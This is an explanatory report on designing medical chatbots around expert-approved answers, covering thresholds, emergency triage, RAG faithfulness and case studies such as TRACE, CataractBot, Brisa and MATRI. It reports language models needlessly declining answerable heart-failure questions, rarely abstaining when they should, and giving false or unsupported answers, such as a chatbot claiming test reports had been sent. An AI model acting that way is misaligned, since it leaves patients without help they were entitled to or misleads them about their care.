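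The probabilities that language models give can be badly calibrated too. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small models on medical exam questions. On the English questions, the better one, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 69% of its answers a probability above 0.99, but only 66% of those answers were right. A chatbot using Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.95 would have shown users all of those answers, including the wrong ones.

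Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides the model's raw scores by a single number that the builder fits on questions with known answers. It removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error in Mariya's tests. Qwen's corrected probabilities on the English questions ranged from roughly 0.27 to 0.83, so with a threshold of 0.95 it would have declined to answer almost all of them. If a wrong answer really is as bad as 20 refusals, declining that often is right for a model that got 44% of the questions wrong.

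Calibration doesn't help separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, though. After correction, the other model, Jais, had nearly the same low probability for most questions, so its probabilities were accurate on average but almost useless for deciding which questions to answer. Qwen's scores were more informative. When Mariya counted only the fifth of the English questions with the highest confidence scores, Qwen's error rate fell from 44% to 10%. Larger models do better on such exams, but a builder should run both checks on whatever software the chatbot uses.

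*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. This is a second reason to set a chatbot's thresholds by group of answers, since its scores may be reliable for questions about inhalers but not for questions about doses.

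A clinician can label a few hundred real messages as matched correctly or not, and the builder can then count how often the matches in each score range were correct. If the clinician checks about 60 matches above a threshold and finds no errors, the builder can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such matches are wrong.

### When the users change

The same chatbot can give a larger share of wrong answers when more of the messages it receives are outside its scope. Suppose 950 of 1,000 messages are within scope. The software answers 80% of these, and 2% of those answers are wrong. It also answers 30% of the 50 messages outside its scope, always wrongly. That makes about 30 wrong answers out of 775, or 4%. If a different group of users sends 1,000 messages and 400 are outside the scope, the same software with the same threshold gives about 130 wrong answers out of 600, or 22%. Rosa's fallback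 and mismatch rates both rose when cancer patients began using it, which fits this pattern.

A confidence threshold can fail when questions differ from those the software was trained on, because it may be confident in wrong answers. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a model on an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions and found it overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. To keep 80% of its answers right, it could answer only 48% of the questions. The researchers then trained a small second model to predict the first one's mistakes, using some unfamiliar questions from a source not used in the test. This let the system answer 56% of the questions at the same accuracy. Predicting the mistakes perfectly would have raised that to 75%.

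A threshold can also keep the average error rate within the limit but exceed it in particular settings. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports tests of thresholds meant to keep the error rate at or below 10% when the data changed. The four systems compared averaged 5% to 6%, but each exceeded the limit in 3 to 6 of its 27 tests. Builders therefore need to label fresh messages and check the threshold whenever they extend a chatbot to a new clinic or language, or add a large batch of new intents.

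### Language models that rarely abstain

Instead of using a threshold, a builder might let a language model decide whether any stored answer fits. This relies on the model choosing "none of these" when none fits, and research on medical questions suggests that models do this poorly.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed key details from medical exam questions and gave language models the option to abstain. Annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and thought abstaining was right for 38. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38, and abstained twice when it didn't need to. The sample is small, but 33 misses out of 38 are hard to attribute to chance. Across the wider tests, larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Listing abstention as an explicit option helped more, which is a reason to let the model return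 0 when no stored answer fits.

Doctors and language models seem to differ in when they decline to answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), both graded written answers and could abstain if they weren't sure. The doctors abstained more often as the questions got harder, but the two models whose grades were closest to theirs never abstained.

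A chatbot that often declines to answer isn't necessarily safe, because it might be declining the wrong questions. A clinician can check this by reviewing the answers it would have given to a sample of declined questions. If those are right as often as the answers it showed, declining hasn't made the shown answers more accurate.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to name the missing information when it refuses. In a medical example, other models assumed details missing from the question and chose a diagnosis. A chatbot limited to approved answers can also name missing information by using fixed texts, such as "I can't answer this without knowing all your medicines. A pharmacist can check them for you."

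### Sorting 109 questions about heart failure

Another approach is to sort questions by subject before looking for an answer. Zhang, Phan and colleagues tested this for a Canadian app whose users can message nurses only during working hours (*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, JMIR Formative Research, 2026). They divided 109 questions into 66 the system should answer, 17 it should answer after a warning to ask a professional, and 26 it should decline. The last group included questions about specific treatments, questions outside the source material and situations that need immediate care.

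The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo then sorted the questions like this:

| Correct decision | Model chose to answer | Model chose to answer with a warning | Model chose to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (66) | 43 | 15 | 8 |
| Answer with a warning (17) | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Decline (26) | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The model declined all 26 questions it should have declined, and 27 of its 29 mistakes were on the cautious side. But it declined 12 questions it should have answered, including what to do about dizziness while taking ACE inhibitors or ARBs, which are common heart medicines, and whether to take these drugs with food. People could well ask either question in the evening, when no nurse is available.

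Despite the perfect score on the 26 questions, the true miss rate could still be around 11% because the sample is so small. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the questions from the pages of a heart-failure website and gave them initial labels, which two researchers then reviewed. Real patients write less tidily, and Zhang and colleagues did no clinical testing.

A more basic problem is that the chatbot gave the same reply to all 26 questions. It began, "Sorry, I don't have enough information to answer your question," then invited the person to try another question and suggested consulting a professional such as a dietitian or pharmacist. That is reasonable for someone asking which drugs doctors recommend, but not for someone who needs an ambulance.

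The study also shows that changing the model can change how often it declines to answer. At a later step, where the model wrote the answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo often declined when the prompt included examples, while GPT-4-Turbo answered most questions with the same prompt. A team that upgrades its language model therefore has to test its refusals again, even if the prompt stays the same.

### What to offer instead of an answer

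The fallback can be much more than an apology:

| Fallback | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | The question has little to do with health | The person guesses |
| Suggested questions | The library has the answer but the wording was unusual | The person picks a similar question with the wrong answer |
| Link to a trusted page | The page covers the question and is easy to read | The person can't find the relevant part |
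| Helpline | The person needs to talk something through | The line is closed, busy or in another country |
| Nurse in the same chat | The question is about symptoms or personal circumstances | Messages arrive faster than nurses can answer |

An apology alone is the simplest fallback and probably the worst for a medical question, because people may then guess, as the Alexa user who asked about ginseng did. The chatbot can at least tell people that it hasn't assessed their symptoms, so they don't take a lack of results as good news.

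The fallback should depend on why the chatbot declined. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the software can't reliably pick between possible answers, from novelty, where the input is very different from the training data. If two stored questions score almost equally, showing both may solve the problem. If nothing in the library is close, suggestions will waste the person's time, and the chatbot should offer human help straight away.

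A better fallback can also raise the best threshold, because it makes declining less harmful. Suppose a wrong answer does five times as much harm as declining with an apology, and the builder replaces the apology with a nurse. If the nurse halves the harm of each refusal, the ratio of the two harms rises to 10, and the middle and high thresholds in the earlier example result in the same total harm. If the nurse reduces the harm to a quarter, the ratio is 20 and the high threshold is best.

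However, the high threshold sends 500 of every 1,000 questions to the nurse, twice as many as the middle one. At five minutes each, they take 42 hours instead of 21. If the clinic can't pay for those hours, people wait, which makes each refusal more harmful again, and the lower threshold may be better. People who are waiting need to know when to expect a reply and what to do if they get worse.

The handover can also affect the professional's judgement. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a finding by Jabbour and colleagues that clinicians who were told a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without a model. Those clinicians were using decision software, so the finding may not apply to nurses answering chat messages. Still, it seems sensible to show the nurse the person's own words first, without a note that the software found nothing.

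Some people will ignore every fallback and ask an open generative chatbot instead.

### Checking for emergencies before matching

A confidence threshold can't protect someone in an emergency, because the confidence score measures how well a question matches an answer, not how much danger the person is in. "Can I take ibuprofen for crushing chest pain?" might closely match the approved answer about ibuprofen. The chatbot therefore needs to check every message for signs of an emergency before it looks for a match. If it finds any, it should skip the matching and show an approved text with the right emergency number.

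This check needs its own threshold because it involves different errors. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the chatbot should show the emergency text whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Most of the warnings near that threshold will be false, so the text must be short and let the person continue, which Tessa's crisis module failed to do.

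Keyword lists are the simplest way to run the check, but they have the same weaknesses here as in matching. Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in India after they leave hospital, instead combines a language model with fixed rules.

### Noora Health's TRACE system

Noora Health's nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, September 2026) describes how software helps the nurses find the emergencies. At first, a language model read each message along with a list of danger signs and decided whether the message was urgent. Its mistakes were hard to trace, and every change to the prompt meant testing the whole system again.

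In the replacement, called TRACE, the language model no longer makes that decision. Software first translates the message into English. The model then identifies which symptoms from a fixed list appear in the message, along with facts such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. Clinicians compiled the list, which links 745 ways of describing a problem to 184 symptoms. For example, "Baby is not moving" and its Hindi equivalent both become "reduced fetal movement".

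Finally, 231 fixed rules determine whether the message is an emergency. In 141 of them, a single symptom, such as a seizure, is enough. The other 90 require a second symptom or a fact about the patient. For example, a burning feeling when urinating during pregnancy counts as an emergency only with a fever, and reduced fetal movement counts only in the second and third trimesters.

The team tested four designs on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. These counts follow from the published rates:

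| Design | Emergencies flagged | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of danger signs (old system) | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| Language model with the clinicians' rules in its prompt | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE without facts about the patient taken from the message | 119 | 28 | 71 |
| TRACE | 119 | 28 | 73 |

TRACE raised recall, the share of emergencies it flags, from 56.5% to 81.0%. Most of the improvement came from the rules, since a language model given them in its prompt did about as well. TRACE adds a way to find out why it made a mistake. The team traced one missed emergency, a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167, to a rule that applied only to patients already enrolled as high-risk. TRACE missed another because the list had no entry for a woman past her due date. Clinicians can fix both problems without changing the language model. The language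 model itself caused a false alarm about a baby's lungs before birth by recording that the mother had trouble breathing.

TRACE costs about one and a half times as much to run as the language model with rules. At the published prices, the difference is about $17 for 50,000 messages, which is tiny compared with a nurse's wages, though Jagga and colleagues call it an obstacle to growth.

Missing 28 of 147 emergencies is still a lot. Given the size of the test, the true miss rate could be from 13% to 26%. Some of the misses may be debatable, since the two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed on only 83% of them, and the senior clinician's label was used when they disagreed. TRACE caught 91% of emergencies in high-risk pregnancies and 76% in routine ones, although these groups were small.

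Between its launch in June 2026 and the paper, TRACE checked 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535, or 18.7%. Clinicians added 48 rules in that time. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, less than half the 38% in the test. A different mix of messages may explain part of the gap, but busy nurses may also not mark every false alarm. They didn't report more missed emergencies than before, but this is weak evidence because they may not report every miss either. If TRACE missed 19% of emergencies after launch, as it did in the test, it failed to flag roughly 4,000 to 5,500.

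TRACE never replies to patients. Nurses at Noora Health answer the messages, so an emergency that TRACE fails to flag should be delayed but not necessarily missed. A public chatbot with the same miss rate and no nurses would give about one in five people with an emergency an ordinary answer or fallback. Using this design in such a chatbot would require much higher recall or a person reading the messages. Nobody yet knows whether TRACE improves patients' health. Noora Health plans a randomised trial of its whole WhatsApp service.

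### Indian languages in Latin letters

Many people in India type their language in Latin letters. A Hindi speaker might write "bleeding ho rahi hai" to report bleeding. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied messages to an Indian maternal health organisation and found that more than 80% of those in Hindi and 73% of those in Telugu were romanized this way. The study had eight language models sort 3,153 messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell.

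All the models did worse on romanized messages than on the same languages in their own scripts. For the strongest models, the average gap was 1 to 8 points in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. For some combinations of model and language, it reached 24 points. To check whether the romanized spelling caused the gap, the researchers wrote one set of health questions in both scripts. The models still scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanized versions.

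The models flagged 65% of emergencies in romanized messages and 67% in native script. The gap was larger for the "insufficient information" category, where the four best models put 25% of romanized non-emergencies, compared with 13% in native script. For emergencies, the figures were 19% and 12%. These messages often contained enough information, and the models' written reasoning sometimes interpreted them correctly. If a chatbot sends every message in this category to the fallback, people who type in Latin letters will get fewer answers than people who ask the same things in their own script.

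Converting every message to native script first can be dangerous. When Khullar and colleagues told GPT-4o to do this and then reason step by step, its recall for romanized emergencies fell from 64% to 52%. Keeping the first decision and using the new instructions only to recheck messages marked "insufficient information" worked better. Recall then rose to 69% for GPT-4o, and from 64% to 72% for another model, Qwen3-80B.

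TRACE translates every message into English before looking for symptoms, and its published results are broken down by language but not by script. A team building a similar system should measure recall for romanized emergencies with and without the translation step. Even with the second look, GPT-4o missed about three in ten romanized emergencies, though newer models may well have narrowed the gap. Messages that remain unclear after the second look should go to a nurse, because some of them will be emergencies.

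## Adding a language model to a library of approved answers

A language model can help match questions to approved answers or spot emergencies without writing anything that users read. Many builders also want it to write text for users, because approved answers can sound stiff, take hours of clinicians' time and never cover everything. The library's guarantee weakens as the model writes more text that no expert checks before users see it.

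### Five uses of a language model

| Use | What the user reads | What the builder can still guarantee | What the builder can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approved answer | An approved answer | An expert has read every text users can see | That the answer fits the question |
| Drafting answers for experts | An approved answer | The same, if the expert reads the final version | That the expert read it carefully |
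| Rephrasing an approved answer | A new version of it | An expert approved the original | That every number and condition is still there |
| Writing from approved documents (RAG) | A new answer | Experts chose the documents | That the answer agrees with them |
| Writing freely when nothing matches | A new answer | Nothing about the content | That the answer has any basis in material experts chose |

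A chatbot that combines several of these uses gives some replies a stronger guarantee than others. Suppose a library answers 760 of 1,000 questions and RAG handles the other 240. Experts have read all the library's answers but none of those from RAG, so the chatbot should show users which kind they are getting.

The 240 questions may also include some that the panel deliberately excluded, such as what dose of steroid tablets to give a child. If the software passes every unmatched question to the model, the model will answer questions that the experts thought too dangerous to answer in advance. Giving excluded subjects their own intents helps prevent this.

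### Brisa's scripts and hidden drafts

Brisa, a chatbot for adults with asthma, used a language model but never showed users the model's output. *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* (Cook, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team led from Imperial College London built Brisa around scripted conversations. It calculated a person's risk of an asthma attack, tracked symptoms each week and gave advice on triggers such as pets and cold weather. Two respiratory physicians reviewed every path through the script. Three asthma nurses and a GP then tested prototypes, and 37% of the testers' comments were about conversations that reached a dead end.

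The team tested Brisa on 150 people in three waves: 12 in April 2023, 38 in July and 100 in October. Each person could use it for 28 days on WhatsApp or a website. Of the 69 people from the last two waves who completed the exit survey, 80% found Brisa's responses helpful and 80% trusted their accuracy. But only 49% felt that the interaction went both ways, and only 46% felt that Brisa responded in a personal way. Users complained of repetition and robotic dialogue.

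The share of people who would recommend Brisa fell from 47% in the second wave to 27% in the third, even though the team had added more approved answers, a help menu and a link to a charity's asthma nurses. Cook and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had raised people's expectations during the year. This is plausible, but the 47% was only 8 of 17 people, and the survey scores didn't differ significantly between the two waves.

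Brisa used GPT-3.5 in two ways. When people described their triggers in their own words, the model picked out the key terms and the software mapped them to a fixed list. From the second wave, people could also type questions, which the software compared with a database of approved answers. If it found no match, it directed the person to a reputable website and an asthma helpline, and GPT-3.5 drafted an answer that the user never saw. A specialist could later edit the draft and add it to the database.

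With this arrangement, the person who asks still gets no answer, but the next person to ask the same question might. The specialist can also reject questions that need a personal reply. For example, one user asked whether to increase the dose of Fostair, an asthma medicine. A fluent draft would not justify adding a general answer to that question to the library. Only 12 people used the feature, and they asked 24 questions, so the study provides little evidence of how much work such drafts save.

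### How a paraphrase loses a condition

If asked for a friendlier version of the approved asthma attack advice for people with a blue reliever inhaler, a model might write, "Take up to ten puffs of your inhaler, and call 999 if that doesn't help." This reads well, but it leaves out which inhaler the advice is for and that people should call as soon as they feel worse. Someone with a MART inhaler, who should stop at six puffs, might take ten, and someone who gets worse after three might finish all ten before calling.

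Brisa's team refused to show generated text because some of it left out things a clinician would consider important. They had told ChatGPT to base its answers on the websites of the National Health Service (NHS) and Asthma + Lung UK, and the answers sounded natural and contained useful information. But an answer about asthma attacks, for example, could give the main steps and omit caveats that matter for certain medicines. The team also compared the NHS wording with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Cook and colleagues note that experts had refined the standard advice with extreme care, so rewording it can make it worse.

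The test used models from 2023, and current ones probably drop fewer caveats. The test was also harder than rephrasing needs to be, because its instruction named a website, which doesn't ensure that the model works from the site's text. A builder today would include the whole approved answer in the prompt and tell the model to keep every condition.

Some evidence on this easier task comes from CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for cataract patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. When a doctor corrected one of its answers, GPT-4 combined the correction with the original, and the result went to the patient without the doctor rereading it. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...*, checked 60 of these combined answers and found that GPT-4 had incorporated the correction properly in all of them. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate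 could still be almost 5%. Incorporating a correction is also easier than keeping every condition from a long answer, which the check didn't test.

Human editors drop conditions too. One of CataractBot's doctors told a patient that reading was fine if it was comfortable with existing glasses. The senior surgeon who edited answers for the library shortened this to say that patients can resume reading during recovery, though the surgeon was at least qualified to judge whether the condition mattered.

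A builder who wants a warmer or simpler style can keep the full guarantee by having experts approve several versions of each answer, so that the model only chooses which version to show. Adding a short version and a plain-language version of each of 500 answers would create 1,000 more texts, which a clinician could check in 500 hours at half an hour each. Opening remarks can also come from an approved list. They need as much care as the answers, since Tessa's worst replies were mostly friendly remarks sent to the wrong person.

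### CataractBot: the answer first, the check later

*CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) used RAG and had experts check the answers, but usually after patients had seen them. The software retrieved the three most relevant passages from documents that hospital staff had chosen, and GPT-4 wrote an answer from them. Patients received the answer at once, with a question mark to show that nobody had verified it. Medical answers then went to the patient's own surgeon, and answers about matters like scheduling and insurance went to a patient coordinator.

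If the expert approved the answer, a green tick replaced the question mark. If not, the patient saw a red cross and a message to wait for a correction. The team had considered holding back every answer until an expert had checked it, but hospital staff persuaded them that patients who had to wait would phone repeatedly or search online.

Sachdeva and colleagues followed CataractBot for 24 weeks, during which 318 patients and family members sent it 1,992 messages. Seven experts verified 91.71% of its responses. They rated 84.52% of the medical answers and 69.46% of the answers about practical matters as accurate and complete. The researchers found only five hallucinations. In one, a patient typed "Reports?" and the chatbot replied that the test reports had already gone to the surgical team.

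The chatbot answered in about nine seconds, while verification took 160 minutes on average. Someone who asked at 7 am whether to eat before surgery could have had breakfast before the surgeon's correction arrived. Experts rejected 319 answers, but 45% of these were replies of "I don't know", which are unlikely to mislead anyone. Patients could have read and acted on the other 174 or so before learning that an expert considered them wrong or incomplete. The message logs can't show how many did.

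Experts never checked about 149 of the answers. Only about 16 of these were medical, and most of the rest came from a rush of practical questions on the day before surgery. Many of those questions were about the patient's own schedule, which the chatbot couldn't see. Answering them also didn't reduce the coordinators' future work, because a reply about one patient's appointment can't go into a shared library.

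Each evening the senior surgeon received a list of corrected answers and decided which general corrections to add to the library. Experts rated 65.60% of answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks, and 84.62% in the last four. The paper reports this as a 19.02% improvement, but it is a rise of 19.02 percentage points, or 29% of the starting figure. The growing library is the most likely cause, but without a comparison group the researchers can't rule out that patients' questions became easier or that experts became more lenient.

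The additions also brought the doctors' disagreements into the library. One surgeon approved an answer that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another corrected it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the library, so CataractBot answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to suit their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the library and showing the editor the library's existing answers to a question before anything new is added.

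They also propose storing answers that experts have approved repeatedly and sending those immediately. CataractBot would then answer the most predictable questions from an approved library. Patients would get answers that an expert had already read, and doctors would have fewer to check. For the remaining questions, the hospital could hold back the chatbot's answers on urgent matters, such as food and medicines on the day of surgery, and have a person reply to those first.

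### MATRI: fixed texts for danger, generated text for the rest

Cook and colleagues suggest another compromise, with approved wording for high-risk topics and generated answers for the rest. MATRI, a maternal health chatbot in India, works roughly like this. Jha, Jain and colleagues (*MATRI*, 2026) built it for an existing WhatsApp service that sent scripted information about pregnancy. Users also typed questions that the scripts couldn't answer, and the service had stored them.

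MATRI first looks for signs of danger. If it finds any, it sends an expert-written text. Otherwise, it retrieves passages from Indian guidelines, and a language model writes an answer from them. A second check then looks for danger in the question and the answer, and can add an expert-written warning or replace the answer with one.

The team tested these checks on 450 messages in English, Hindi and Assamese, based on 150 invented patients. MATRI recognised 239 of the 270 that needed urgent care, or 88.5%, and raised 24 false alarms. It did better on immediate emergencies, recognising 131 of 135, although it gave 14 of those a lower urgency than they needed. These figures aren't comparable with the 81% for TRACE, which came from real messages. The second check accounted for 160 of MATRI's 263 alerts, so removing the language model from this design would probably also remove much of its ability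 to detect emergencies.

For the quality of the answers, the team used 781 of the stored questions and had another language model score each reply from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The average scores for correctness and completeness were:

| Version | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1.52 | 1.63 |
| Language model with guidelines | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| Language model with guidelines and safety checks | 1.39 | 1.74 |

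Giving the model good documents didn't make its answers more correct by this measure. The version with safety checks scored 0.18 higher on average, but the expert-written texts can't explain much of that gain, because only 17 of the 781 questions triggered one. Even if all 17 answers had gone from the worst score to the best, the average would have risen by just 0.04. The automated scores agreed only modestly with those of three maternal health experts, who didn't always agree with each other.

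In February 2026 the service began randomly assigning new users to MATRI or to its older system, which matched questions to intents. About 15,000 people in each group had been enrolled for at least 14 days when the team analysed the results. Roughly a fifth of each group asked anything, but the MATRI group sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages per person. People may have found the answers more useful, or they may have needed more attempts to get what they wanted. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the higher message count doesn't show that anyone's knowledge or health improved.

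### Rosie: from stored passages to written answers

Rosie, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in the US, at first answered questions with passages from vetted sources rather than generated text. Nguyen, Aparicio and colleagues ran a pilot in 2023, described in *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* (2024), using about 73,000 passages from 60 sources, including hospitals and government agencies. The software showed the passage that best fitted each question, with a link.

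Of the 15 women who used Rosie for three months, 12 were dissatisfied with some of its answers. One said that answers were sometimes meant for an older or younger child than hers. Another, who was pregnant, asked about her own symptoms and got answers about a child's. Vetting the websites couldn't have prevented these mismatches.

The team then expanded the collection to more than 1.8 million passages. Reading them at a minute each would take one person 30,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work. So "vetted sources" can only mean that someone approved the websites, which is a much weaker check than approving each answer.

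*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Spanish version in which a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes each reply from ten retrieved passages. If a message contains crisis terms, the software skips the model and shows a fixed safety message. The 13 women who rated the answers gave them an average of 4.54 out of 5 for satisfaction. That is encouraging, but the women weren't checking the answers against guidelines, and the researchers paid them 50 cents for each health question they asked.

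Rosie also highlights the sentences in its answers that closely resemble the source passages, and links to the sources. This could help a careful reader, but Rosie measures resemblance with embeddings, which handle numbers and negation badly. It might still highlight a sentence that changed "up to six puffs" to "up to ten puffs". Software that compares every number and drug name in the answer with the source would catch that error.

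### How often RAG answers depart from their sources

Published figures for how faithful RAG answers are to their sources range from about 50% to 90%, largely because researchers define faithfulness differently. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) splits each answer into separate claims and labels them. Its faithfulness score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and its hallucination rate is the share that the evidence contradicts:

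$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{contradicted claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the documents support seven of them, contradict one and don't mention the other two. Its faithfulness is 70% and its hallucination rate is 10%. The answer would score 90% on a test that counts only contradictions as errors.

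*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a lenient test of faithfulness, which checks whether an answer contradicts the supplied passages. Scores were between 89.3% and 90.2% whichever retrieval method supplied the passages, but rose to 97.8% when the model received no passages, because there was nothing to contradict. A vendor who quotes a high faithfulness score should therefore also say how the test treats claims that the sources don't mention.

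It also matters whether a score counts claims or whole answers. If 90% of claims are faithful and an answer contains five independent claims, the chance that all five are faithful is

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

*Healthier LLMs* (2026) applied a stricter standard to whole answers to public health questions. An answer failed if it included guidance from the retrieved passages that the question didn't call for. The best model passed 64% of the time, and other large models passed about half to two-thirds of the time. Most of the larger models' answers were clear and complete, so their main fault was saying too much. Extra guidance may be harmless in an answer about vitamins, but a sentence about a different inhaler could be dangerous during an asthma attack. Answers were less faithful when the right passage ranked lower among those retrieved, so improving the ranking may help.

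A faithfulness score doesn't detect omissions, because an answer can be faithful in every sentence and still lack a warning. In Boie and colleagues' test, the specialist rated most of the breast cancer chatbot's answers as correct but only 69.2% as complete. They report that two of the potentially harmful answers left out caveats about the cancer drug abemaciclib, and one of these didn't cover its use before menopause.

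Stronger models seem to have narrowed part of the gap. In *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024), 24 models answered the same questions from cataract patients, using the same passages. The quality of the answers varied widely, so the choice of model matters even when the documents are identical. Answers were also generally less accurate in Indian languages than in English. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares two small models that can run on a phone. On one set of questions, with three different prompts, the older Gemma 3n gave 4, 11 and 15 dangerous answers, while the newer Gemma 4 gave 0, 1 and 0. The paper warns against relying on such small counts, but the difference is large and consistent.

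No study here measures the same thing across several generations of models, so how much they have improved is uncertain. Flat contradictions and dangerous answers have probably become much rarer, but the *Healthier LLMs* results suggest that models in 2026 still often add unrequested material. Makers have released stronger models since these tests. A builder can measure the difference by giving an old and a new model the same questions and passages, then having clinicians check the answers for contradictions, additions and omissions.

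A model that stays faithful to its source will still give a wrong answer if the software retrieves the wrong passage. *MAM-AI* tests the models separately from retrieval by giving each one passages already known to be relevant, and describes the resulting scores as an upper limit on what users would get.

### When nothing matches

RAG chatbots can behave very differently when their documents don't contain an answer. CataractBot had instructions to say "I don't know", and did so for 9.30% of medical questions. For 24 of 104 questions, Boie and colleagues' chatbot reported that it had found nothing relevant in its 13 carefully chosen guidelines, then answered anyway from what the model had learned in training, so the guidelines could not ensure that those answers were correct.

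The specialist rated all 15 of the chatbot's answers about diet and supplements as correct, even though the chatbot found no relevant documents for 7 of the questions. A good model can answer many ordinary medical questions without such documents, and today's models can answer more than GPT-4 could in 2024. However, nobody can review generated answers in advance, and a chatbot's makers can introduce them without its clinical team noticing, as happened with a generative upgrade to Tessa.

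Chow's rule gives a rough idea of when letting the model write its own answers is worth the risk. Suppose the model answers the 240 unmatched questions from the earlier example, and 5.8% of its answers are potentially harmful, the rate across all of the breast cancer chatbot's answers. The builder would replace 240 refusals with about 14 potentially harmful answers. If the other answers do no harm, this reduces total harm only if a harmful answer is less than about 17 times as bad as a refusal. That may be true for questions about diet but probably not for questions about chemotherapy. If only 1% of answers were harmful, the limit would rise to 100 times.

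A team that lets the model write its own answers can restrict them to a list of low-risk subjects and label them clearly. For everything else, Brisa's approach is safer. It refers the user to a helpline and gives the specialist a draft that the user doesn't see. Buyers can test a chatbot by asking several questions that its documents don't cover and seeing whether it declines to answer.

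## Testing, monitoring and updating the chatbot

Before releasing a chatbot, and again after every change, the builder should send it a fixed set of test messages and compare each reply with the one the experts expect. The chatbot shows only stored texts, so software can do most of the comparing by checking whether the right text appears. An open generative chatbot's wording can vary from one run to the next, so someone has to judge each reply.

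### Five kinds of test message

| Kind | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored question | "How do I clean my inhaler?" | Its own answer |
| Reworded question | "whats the best way to wash my puffer" | The same answer |
| Near miss | "how do i clean my nebuliser" | Anything except the inhaler answer |
| Out of scope | "can my cat catch my cold" | The fallback |
| Emergency | "cant breathe and inhaler not working" | The emergency text |

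Every stored question should bring up its own answer. If one doesn't, the library probably contains two answers to nearly the same question. Testing a library of 500 answers with 16 wordings each takes 8,000 messages, which software can send automatically.

The reworded questions should come from real users or from people who haven't seen the stored wordings. When the chatbot fails on one, the builder can add it to the library, but then needs a new question for the test because the old one is now stored.

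Clinicians should write the near-miss questions by changing one fact that alters the advice, such as an age, a drug or a pregnancy. Two for each of the 500 answers would make 1,000. Out-of-scope messages should include the subjects the panel excluded, and emergency messages should include misspellings and every language and script that users type in.

Each kind of test question needs its own score. If all 8,000 stored questions pass and 200 of the 1,000 near misses fail, the combined score is 97.8%, even though one near miss in five gets a wrong answer.

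### How a new answer captures old questions

Suppose an asthma library contains the question "Can I take ibuprofen if I have asthma?" A user types "is it ok to take ibuprofen with my inhaler", which scores 0.84 against that question. This is above the confidence threshold of 0.80, so the user gets the right answer. The team then adds an answer to "Is it OK to take hay fever tablets with my inhaler?" The same message scores 0.87 against the new question because they share so many words. The next person who sends it gets advice about hay fever tablets instead of the ibuprofen warning. A reviewer who reread the ibuprofen answer would not find the problem, because that answer has not changed.

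The chatbot can also start giving the new answer to questions it used to decline. Someone who asks about taking beta blockers with an inhaler might previously have got the fallback and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. Now the chatbot might reply that the tablets are fine, which is dangerous because some beta blockers can trigger asthma attacks. If the chatbot uses an intent classifier, retraining it for the new intent can also shift messages from one older intent to another, even when both are unrelated to the new one.

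The builder can run the last 5,000 real messages through the old and new versions of the chatbot and list those whose reply changed. This is much easier than checking every pair of answers by hand, since 500 answers make 124,750 pairs. If 60 replies changed, a clinician can read them all in about an hour. Some changes will be improvements, such as a correct answer replacing a fallback. For the others, the builder can link the user's wording to the answer the chatbot should have given, then run the tests again.

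### How many conversations to read

Users will write things that no tester thought of, so someone also has to read real conversations. Suppose a clinician reads *n* conversations, chosen at random, and finds no harmful reply. If the true share of conversations with a harmful reply is *p*, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

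$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Conversations read, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful share | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1 hour |
| 300 | About 1% | 10 hours |
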